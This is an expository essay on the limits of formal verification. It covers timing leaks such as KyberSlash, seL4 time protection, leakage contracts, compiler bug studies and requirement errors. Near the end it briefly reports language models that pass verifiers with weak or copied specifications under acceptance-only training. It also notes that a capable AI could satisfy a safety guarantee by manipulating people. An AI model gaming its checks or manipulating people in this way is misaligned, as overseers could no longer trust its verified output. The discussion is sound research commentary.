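*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early timing attack that recovered passwords on TENEX, a 1970s operating system. Cryptographers became widely aware of timing attacks in 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that timing could reveal secret keys. He listed branches, cache hits, and instructions such as multiplication and division, which take longer for some numbers than for others, as sources of timing variation. He also warned that compiler optimizations could introduce unexpected variation.

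The Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, exploit speculative execution. To save time, a processor often predicts which way a branch will go and runs the instructions there before it has evaluated the condition. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the instructions may already have changed the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. How long later memory accesses take can then depend on what those instructions read. A program can therefore leak data that, according to its source code, it never uses.

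### Constant-time programming

Cryptographers respond to timing attacks with rules for writing code. A program is "constant-time" if it does not

1. branch on a secret,
2. use a secret to choose a memory address, or
3. pass a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its operands.

The name "constant time" is slightly misleading, since the running time may still depend on public data, such as the length of a message. The first rule is that code must not branch on secrets, because two paths through the code can take different amounts of time. The second is that secrets must not determine which memory addresses the code accesses, because cached data loads faster than uncached data. The third, which is easier to forget, is that secrets must not be passed to instructions whose running time depends on their inputs. According to *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*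 (2025), the usual policy contains only the first two rules, although multiplication on one small Arm processor and division on many others take a variable amount of time.

The rules replace a question about time with one about the program text, which verification tools can handle. The tool ct-verif combines two copies of a program that have the same public inputs but may have different secrets. It uses a solver to prove that both copies take the same branches, use the same addresses and give the same operands to variable-time instructions. In another method, programmers label each value as secret or public, and a type checker rejects any division, comparison or array lookup that involves a secret. Making a secret value public requires an explicit declassification, which a person has to review.

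### KyberSlash

Kyber, a method for sharing encryption keys, became the ML-KEM standard. Cryspen's verified library for ML-KEM had the wrong rounding formula in its specification. Kyber's official reference code avoided branches and memory accesses that depended on secrets, but its timing leaked secret keys in two places. Bernstein and colleagues named the faults KyberSlash1 and KyberSlash2 after the division sign (/) in the code.

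In one step of decryption, the program turns a secret number t between 0 and 3328 into a single bit by calculating

$$\left\lfloor \frac{2t + 1664}{3329} \right\rfloor \bmod 2.$$

Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication, which takes constant time on most processors. A programmer who compiled the code with common settings and read the resulting instructions would have found no division. But gcc generally keeps the division instruction when set to produce small code, a common choice for small devices. On the Arm Cortex-A55, dividing by 3329 takes 3 clock cycles if the number being divided is between 1 and 8,191, and 4 cycles if it is between 8,192 and 131,071. The formula crosses that boundary at t = 3,264, so the time depends on the secret.

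Bernstein and colleagues showed that a timing difference of a few cycles was enough to recover the key. Using KyberSlash1 on a Raspberry Pi 2, they succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials, each taking two to four hours. Using KyberSlash2 on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, they again succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials, in about four minutes. Kyber's developers replaced the divisions with explicit multiplications in December 2023, and many other libraries also issued patches.

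Verification contributed to the discovery. Several of the paper's authors, three of whom worked at Cryspen, were preparing to verify a Rust version of Kyber. They labelled every value secret by default and marked the public ones by hand. The type checker immediately rejected a division on a secret value, the vulnerability known as KyberSlash1.

The type checker didn't catch KyberSlash2, because ciphertexts had been labelled as public. That label fits a ciphertext sent over an open network, but not the one a device computes when it checks for tampering. To do that check, the device decrypts the Kyber ciphertext it received, encrypts the result again and compares the two ciphertexts. The second never leaves the device, and it can depend on the secret key if the sender has manipulated the first. After KyberSlash2 was discovered, the label was corrected, and the type checker then flagged that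 division too. The checker worked as designed both times, but it relied on a person's judgement about which values were secret.

### Compilers that preserve the property

A proof about source code doesn't cover what the compiler does with it. A compiler could change the full-length password comparison to stop at the first mismatch and still count as correct, because the program would return the same answers. The usual compiler correctness theorem, such as CompCert's, covers a program's behaviour but not its running time, so compilation, like other refinements, can introduce a timing leak even when the theorem holds.

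Under a stronger theorem, if two runs of the source program take the same branches and use the same addresses, the corresponding runs of the compiled program must also match each other. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) cites several proofs of this kind, including one for a C compiler and a 2025 proof that also accounts for speculative execution. Developers can instead check the machine code directly, as the team behind another ML-KEM implementation did.

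Checking machine code for timing leaks still requires knowing which instructions take constant time. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) describes a verified path from WebAssembly, a portable code format for browsers and servers, to machine code. It reports a clear difference in multiplication time on the Cortex-A53 when both numbers were longer than 32 bits. The approach relies on DIT, an Arm mode in which the manufacturer guarantees that the time of certain instructions does not depend on the data. On processors that support DIT, the timing assumptions can be trusted without measuring every new model.

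Developers who can't prove the property can look for violations in compiled programs. Bernstein and colleagues extended the testing tool Valgrind to report divisions on secret data. They first ran it on about 1,300 implementations from a public collection of cryptographic code, nearly all designed to avoid secret-dependent branches and array lookups. The run took 87 minutes and flagged several divisions, all in New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber, and only when gcc compiled it for small size. A test like this covers only the compiled versions and code paths that are run.

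### Time protection in seL4

An operating system, by contrast, has to stop one program from learning another's secrets even if the second program is badly written or helps to leak them. The seL4 kernel's proofs show that it does this for data that programs store and read. The seL4 Foundation has also announced a completed proof of security isolation for the kernel's code on 64-bit Arm processors, under listed assumptions. But *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that the approach has no concept of time and therefore supports no claim about timing.

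Programs that take turns on one processor share its caches. If the first program has filled part of a cache, the second finds its own data missing there and runs more slowly, which tells it something about the first. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that operating systems should prevent this as systematically as they protect memory. The kernel has to do three things:

1. It divides the large caches by giving each group of programs, called a domain, memory addresses that map to its own part of the cache.
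2. It resets the small caches and predictors inside the processor core whenever it switches domains, since it can't divide them.
3. It then waits until a fixed time before starting the next domain, because the reset takes longer when the cache is fuller.

Ge and colleagues found that Intel-compatible and Arm processors lacked instructions to reset some of this hidden state, so the kernel could not close every channel. Researchers at ETH Zürich and UNSW Sydney have since added such an instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor, which increased the chip area by 0.4%. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) report a 1.0% performance loss on a faster and more complex core.

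To prove that the method works, Buckley and colleagues had to deal with the unknown order of memory accesses. They don't try to predict it. For each domain, the specification keeps a set of all addresses that the kernel might touch while that domain runs, and it can include a whole object even if the kernel reads only part of it. The proof then covers every possible sequence of accesses within this set. This fits refinement, as long as

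$$\text{touched by the program} \;\subseteq\; \text{predicted by the specification} \;\subseteq\; \text{the domain's own partition}.$$

A more detailed program may access memory in a different order or touch fewer addresses, but it must not touch any outside the set. This requires a proof at each level. Liang points out in *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection* that one has to show separately that a C program stays inside a partition, even if a Haskell program with the same behaviour is known to do so.

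The team also measured how much information a program in one domain could send to another through the cache. When the two domains shared one copy of the kernel's code, the channel's capacity was 9.6 thousandths of a bit. With a separate copy for each domain, it fell to 0.1 thousandths, which is what sampling error alone would produce. The formal work also showed that one of the original countermeasures, loading shared data into the cache in advance, was unreliable.

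*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes the work of adding these requirements to seL4's existing proofs as ongoing. Many of those proofs assume that reading memory changes nothing, but now every read has to appear in the set of touched addresses. According to the slides for *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), the original plan still broke more than 685 proofs after the first repairs. The model assumes completely isolated domains and a single core without hardware threads. It leaves out memory controllers, as well as heat, power and other physical channels.

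### Contracts about what a processor may leak

Constant-time rules and time protection both depend on facts about processors that the manuals traditionally leave out. A leakage contract supplies these facts by listing, for each instruction a program runs, the information that may leak, such as the address of a memory access. Each run of the program therefore has a record of everything the contract allows to leak. A processor satisfies the contract if any two runs that an attacker can tell apart have different records.

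Reineke gives the example of a small processor on which a division takes 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. This processor satisfies the contract "a division reveals its divisor" but not the contract "a division reveals the number being divided". Under the second contract, dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 give the same record, but the first takes 1 cycle and the second takes 32.

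If a program's record never depends on secrets, two runs with different secrets have the same record. If the processor also satisfies the contract, then by the definition above the attacker can't tell the runs apart and learns nothing about the secrets. Programmers can therefore reason about the contract without knowing how the chip works inside, and chip designers can change the internals as long as the contract still holds.

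Kyber's code always divides by 3329, so it would be safe on Reineke's small processor, where division time depends only on the divisor. On the Cortex-A55, division time also depends on the number being divided, so a valid contract for that chip has to list both.

A contract can also list more than necessary. The first contract above lists the whole divisor as leaked, although an attacker can find out only whether it is 0 or 1. Programmers who rely on it may have to avoid code that would be safe.

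The older constant-time rules amount to a contract about what processors may leak, and Spectre showed that modern processors violate it. The 2020 paper *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* therefore introduced contracts that also cover leaks from instructions that processors run and later discard. Arm, Intel and the designers of RISC-V now guarantee data-independent timing for selected instructions, but Reineke notes that these guarantees don't rule out variation caused by speculation. How to express the guarantees precisely as contracts is still an open question.

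### Testing processors against contracts

Researchers have proved that some simple open-source processors satisfy contracts. The methods don't yet scale to complex commercial chips, whose designs are also secret, so those chips have to be tested from outside.

*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extends Revizor, a tool that tests processors for side channels. Revizor generates a random program and a set of inputs, and runs them both on the real chip and in a simple model of the expected leaks. If the model allows only memory addresses to leak, two inputs that lead to the same addresses should leave the same traces in the cache. If the traces consistently differ, the chip has leaked something unexpected, and a person investigates. A simple model is enough to test a very complicated processor, because the tool checks only whether inputs with the same expected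 leaks leave different traces on the chip.

The team tested the barriers between users' programs, the kernel and virtual machines on three Intel and three AMD processors for a total of 88 machine-days. They found many known leaks and four new ones, with only two false alarms. One of the new leaks exposed cached memory from one virtual machine to another, and another exposed values the kernel had recently stored. AMD assigned four official vulnerability numbers after the reports.

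Errors in a chip are cheaper to fix before manufacture. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies similar random tests to processor designs, using one contract for constant-time code and another for designs meant to limit speculative leaks.

Other researchers derive the contract from the processor. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) produces contracts proven to cover everything the modelled attacker can see, but people still have to suggest the kinds of leak to consider. A 2026 paper, *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs*, addresses processors whose design isn't available. A contract based only on observed runs can miss a leak that none of those runs triggered.

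### Channels outside the extended model

Each of these extensions covers only the channels it specifies. Kyber's code followed the two most common constant-time rules but leaked through division. A program that follows all three rules can still leak through speculation. A proof that covers both these rules and speculation may leave out power consumption, which can reveal data even to an attacker who measures only time. Many processors adjust their clock speed according to power use, which can depend on the data, so two runs with the same number of clock cycles can take different amounts of time.

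A separate contract can cover power consumption, and researchers have proved that a small open-source processor called Ibex satisfies one. But designers can only model the channels they think of. Adding more channels also makes the proofs harder and the permitted programs slower, so it makes sense to start with what a realistic attacker can measure. For a server in a locked room, timing measured over the network is more urgent than radio emissions, while for a stolen bank card, power matters as well.

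### Measuring the real device

Measurements on the finished device include physical effects that no model describes, such as those Thompson's evolved circuit relied on. A typical timing test runs the program many times with two inputs that should take equally long, then uses statistics to decide whether the times differ. *SILENT* (2025) uses KyberSlash as a test case for such statistics. On a Raspberry Pi 2B, the paper compares an input expected to cause a slow division with one expected to cause a fast one, a difference of 20 cycles.

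A test that finds no difference may have used too few measurements. Bernstein and colleagues needed 24,576 decryptions to recover a Kyber key through KyberSlash2 on the Cortex-M4, and 1,500 times as many (36,864,000) for the same version of Kyber on the noisier Cortex-A55. A short test on the A55 could easily have missed the leak. The choice of inputs matters too, because comparing two inputs that both cause fast divisions won't show the leak. Timing tests also don't detect leaks through power consumption.

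Results from one chip also may not apply to another. In the decryption formula above, the division becomes slower at t = 3,264 on the Cortex-A55 and at t = 833 on the Cortex-A72, where the time rises from 3 cycles to 5. The same program therefore leaks different information about the secret on the two processors, and a new chip, compiler or compiler setting requires a new test.

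## Counting errors removed against errors moved

Formal checking removes some errors and leaves others where the checker can't find them, and writing the specification adds a few new ones. In the earlier sorting example, a proof attempt exposes a loop that skips the last element. If the customer forgets to ask for ties to stay in their original order, the specification omits that requirement too. Writing < for ≤ in the specification is an error that formalizing introduces.

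Call these removed, moved and new errors. Moved errors include wrong assumptions about the surroundings that a programmer would have made anyway, such as a network that never repeats a packet. If R is the number of removed errors and N the number of new ones, then

$$\text{errors with formal checking} \;=\; \text{errors without it} \;-\; R \;+\; N.$$

Moved errors are counted both before and after they move, so they don't change the total. They can still do more harm than before if people stop testing a program once someone has proved it correct.

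### What a fair count would need

One could measure all three by giving many pairs of teams the same request in ordinary words. In each pair, one team writes and tests a program, and the other also writes a specification and proves that its program meets it. People who know what the customer wanted then spend equal time looking for errors in each program. The number of errors found only in the ordinary program is an estimate of R. Errors found in both programs have moved, and errors found only in the verified program are new.

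Counting errors removed against errors moved would be expensive, and even a broad recent survey contains nothing close to such a count. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023, last revised in January 2026) lists more than 30 verified systems in use. Its table gives each system's proof tool, code size and effort where known, but has no column for defects.

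The bug counts people compare depend on much besides the number of errors. The three verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had 16 known bugs in about 108,000 lines, or 0.15 per thousand lines. The seL4 kernel had about 18 per thousand. But seL4's developers counted defects while building the kernel, whereas Fonseca's team examined published systems. Many of the 108,000 lines are also proofs.

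### One test for verified and unverified compilers

A better comparison applies the same test to both kinds of software. Yang, Chen and colleagues did this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), using Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith has to avoid the C standard's 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and not depend on its 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour.

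In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, was no exception at first. Its version 1.6 for PowerPC processors got the expression

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

wrong. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the compiled code returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Two others came from CompCert's formal description of PowerPC instructions, which didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. These did little harm because the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the number.

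Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, which optimizes the program, but found many in the same part of other compilers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in the early 2011 development version after about six years of processor time.

CompCert does fewer optimizations than other compilers, which leaves fewer places for bugs, and Csmith doesn't generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion. But Csmith concentrates on the part of a compiler where CompCert's competitors failed, so the count of zero is hard to explain without the proof. R is large for the optimizer. The front-end bugs were in code the proof didn't cover, and the two PowerPC bugs look new, since they were mistakes in a formal description that an ordinary compiler doesn't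 have.

The same study shows why bug totals are a poor measure of quality for ordinary compilers. The researchers reported 202 bugs in LLVM and 79 in GCC, but in a test of a million random programs, the newest LLVM version mistranslated about 2 and the newest GCC about 54. LLVM's developers often fixed bugs within hours, which made it easier to find more, because common bugs can hide rare ones. With the commercial compilers, the team mostly stopped after a few bugs because the vendors weren't keen to hear about them.

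### What the seL4 proof removed

The seL4 kernel's developers recorded in detail what their proof revealed during development. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does, a more detailed executable specification of how it does it, and the C code. They first proved that the executable specification matches the abstract one, then that the C code matches the executable one.

The first proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. Before the second proof began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The second proof exposed another 144.

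Most of the 144 errors were simple. Programmers had mistyped something, misread the specification or forgotten to update the code after a change. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code tested for zero. Many of these errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

R is at most 144 for the C code, since more testing would have found some of the defects anyway. The proof also corrected the specifications. In 34 places it led to restrictions that users needed to see, such as a maximum size for certain identifiers. An abstract specification that demanded too little would not have made the proof fail, and the record contains no estimate of how many such errors remain.

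### Where spacecraft software went wrong

In 1993, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory traced the causes of 209 safety-related errors in software that nobody had proved correct. Of these, 87 came from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, and all were found during integration and system testing. According to a summary of her paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), about half were behavioural faults, in which the software did not do what its functional requirements demanded.

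Lutz found that the main cause of the faults was that people had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of those cases, a requirement was missing. A proof against the written requirements would have passed, because the omission would have moved into the formal specification. A proof may catch a misreading of a written requirement, but not if a programmer with the same misunderstanding writes the specification.

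Lutz's sample leaves out the simple slips fixed before system testing, so requirements probably account for a larger share of it than of all the errors the teams made. The seL4 defects had the opposite bias, because the proof could reveal only disagreements between the code and its specification. Both findings can therefore be true of the same project.

Later reviews found much the same pattern as Lutz. A review team described in a NASA magazine article (2013) traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of what a function or interface required, not to coding errors. In a later NASA bulletin on 55 software failures, 40% came from missing code, including code for situations that no requirement had mentioned. None came from a compiler, programming language, operating system or development tool. By this record, removing the hundreds of compiler bugs that Csmith found would prevent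 few failures in flight. A count of removed errors needs to weight them by the harm they would have done.

Lutz nevertheless recommended formal specification, alongside requirements in ordinary language. Formalizing requirements can expose a gap before there is code to verify, as it did with the inconsistent telephone-network requirements. She also recommended defensive checks on inputs and better communication between teams.

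### The rates side by side

The table collects figures for errors that remained in formal statements and specifications, or in answers to loosely worded problems.

| Material | What counted as an error | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Conjectures*, evaluation set | the statement is unfaithful | 14 of 100 | 14% |
| *Formal Conjectures*, evaluation set | the statement is unprovable as written | 4 of 100 | 4% |
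| ProofNet, Lean 4 statements | the entry contains a mistake | 118 of 371 | 32% |
| miniF2F | the statement is unprovable as written | 16 of 488 | 3% |
| GPT-5.2's translations that two models had accepted | an expert did not confirm fidelity | 3 of 70 | 4% |
| Amazon's proofs about C code | mistake in a specification or its supporting code | 6 in 169 proofs | about 4 per 100 proofs |
| IBM's chip specifications, first runs | the specification passed vacuously | no totals published | about 20% |
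| Altered Dafny programs | the verifier accepted the altered program | 30,459 of 106,976 | 28% |
| Aletheia's correct answers to Erdős problems | the answer missed the intended question | 50 of 63 | 79% |

The two figures for unprovable statements, 4% and 3%, are the easiest to compare because people can agree on what counts. But the 4% comes from only 100 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The 14% and 32% both come from deliberate checks of a fixed set for any kind of mistake. Experts had reviewed the first set before publication, while the second was carried over from an older version of Lean with few changes, which probably explains much of the gap.

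GPT-5.2 translated textbook theorems and one expert checked the result, whereas half of the *Formal Conjectures* sample consists of research problems, and several rounds of checks contributed to its error count. The difference between 4% and 14% therefore doesn't show that language models now translate more faithfully than people.

The other rows measure different things. The 28% is not the share of weak specifications, because many altered programs behave exactly like the original. The 79% depends on how hard the intended problems were for Aletheia. One faulty definition can affect many of Amazon's proofs. The IBM figure covers only first attempts, which engineers then repaired.

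Every row describes errors that remained after formal checking, so none gives R. The rows also mix moved errors with new ones, although the *Formal Conjectures* corrections can be split into the two kinds. Translation into Lean introduced 87% of the corrected errors, and formalization exposed the rest, some of which had been in the literature for decades.

Recent experiments with language models come closer to a controlled comparison. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages, it produced 149 more statements that compiled, but 67 of those (45%) had the wrong meaning. In those cases, a compilation error had been replaced by a less obvious error in meaning.

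### An old argument about proofs of programs

People argued about this balance long before there was much to count. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". In mathematics, they argued, a published proof is only a first step towards confidence, and colleagues find errors as they read, restate, generalize and use it. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof about colouring maps was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. When American and Japanese topologists obtained contradictory results, neither group could find a mistake in the other's long calculation, and opinion shifted towards the Americans only after a third group found another proof.

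They argued that formal proofs about programs can't go through this process because the proofs are too long and dull for anyone to read, so people have to believe them blindly or not at all. They added that real programs change constantly and have complicated specifications.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who works on verification, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* of the same journal. He later wrote that the paper contained excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, and that it framed the debate as a choice between reasonable engineers who ignore verification and the most naive supporters of verification.

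The objection about reading mostly no longer applies, because a kernel now checks each step so that people don't have to. CompCert is a fair test, and forty years after the paper, a post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), quoted the Csmith result in CompCert's favour. The objection about change has held up better. After the first seL4 proof, adding one feature that affected less than 5% of the code required about a person-year of re-verification, roughly 17% of the original effort, though small local changes needed little work.

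The social process that mathematicians used to apply to proofs has moved to the statements. For example, participants in the forum for Erdős's problems argued over which version of problem 728 to treat as the real one. De Millo and colleagues hinted at this in one of their epigraphs, where the logician J. Barkley Rosser asks how anyone could show that a precise definition matches a vague intuition.

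In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection. He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, because that is a physical process. Most people who verify software now accept this and state their theorems as conditional on the hardware and other parts of the trusted computing base. KyberSlash and the Spectre attacks exploit hardware behavior that such conditions can overlook. Still, Fetzer's argument applies to every claim about a machine, including those based on tests, so it is not a reason to prefer unverified software.

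### When the specification is long, or a machine wrote it

The usual reply to the worry about moved errors is that a specification is shorter than the program and easier to inspect. This is clearly true for the Kepler conjecture, where a reader has to check about a page of statement and basic facts instead of 450,000 lines of proof script.

For software, the advantage of reading the specification instead of the implementation is often smaller. The abstract specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines, against 8,700 lines of C. Its developers say it is a third of the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts, which probably helps a reader more than its length does. Huang and colleagues list the ratio of specification to implementation for 23 systems, and in about two thirds of them it is 1 or more. But their ratio for seL4 is 100, so for some systems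 they must count proof text as well as what a person has to read.

A long specification can still be useful without inspection because it describes the program's behaviour a second time, and the proof fails wherever the specification and the program disagree. The proof should have failed in this way at the wrong rounding constant in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM.

This protection requires the two descriptions to have different mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They contrast this with an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which independently written versions of a program shared many errors. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs occur in stages that work on an internal form of the program, and that this form differs between compilers.

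A language model that writes both the program and the specification from the same request has no such diversity. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, the system copied a buggy loop into its own definition of "maximum", and the buggy program passed. The reply about short specifications is also weaker when the model writing them is rewarded for passing the verifier. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, training on acceptance alone made far more of the largest model's specifications pass the verifier but made hardly any of them stronger. A short specification from such a system may be short because it requires very little, and a person has to notice what is missing.

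### Proposals for AI with guarantees

Some researchers hope to use formal proof to make powerful AI systems safe. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes an approach with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The certificate may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than an absolute proof.

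The approach relies on the reply about short specifications. Nobody can read a large neural network, but people might be able to read and debate a world model and a definition of harm. Andrew Dickson disputed this in a critique later that year. He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world would need far more complete rules and measurements than anyone has for human bodies or societies. This is close to Fetzer's objection, but Dickson's is a practical doubt that an adequate model can be built soon enough to matter.

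The world model can allow more behaviour than ever occurs, just as a leakage contract may list more leaks than a chip has. The guarantee still holds if reality stays within what the model allows, but fewer systems qualify. For a robot arm in a fenced-off cell, such a model seems feasible, and engineers can test it against the real arm. For a system that talks to millions of people, a model loose enough to include everything they might do may rule out every useful action. The definition of harm might fit on one line, but its terms would depend on the world model, so a reviewer would have to read both.

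A guarantee of the form "if people behave as modelled, no harm occurs" can also be satisfied by making people behave differently from the model. The arbiter that never grants a request satisfied its specification in this way, by making the assumption false, and a capable AI system would have more ways to do this with people. The repairs for controllers work on models with a limited number of states, which are far simpler than any model of society.

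Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple. Verification of ordinary software is much further along. The systems in the table by Huang and colleagues include compilers, cryptographic libraries, operating systems, train control and a nuclear power station's software. None of them is a machine-learning system, and none needed a formal definition of harm to people in general.
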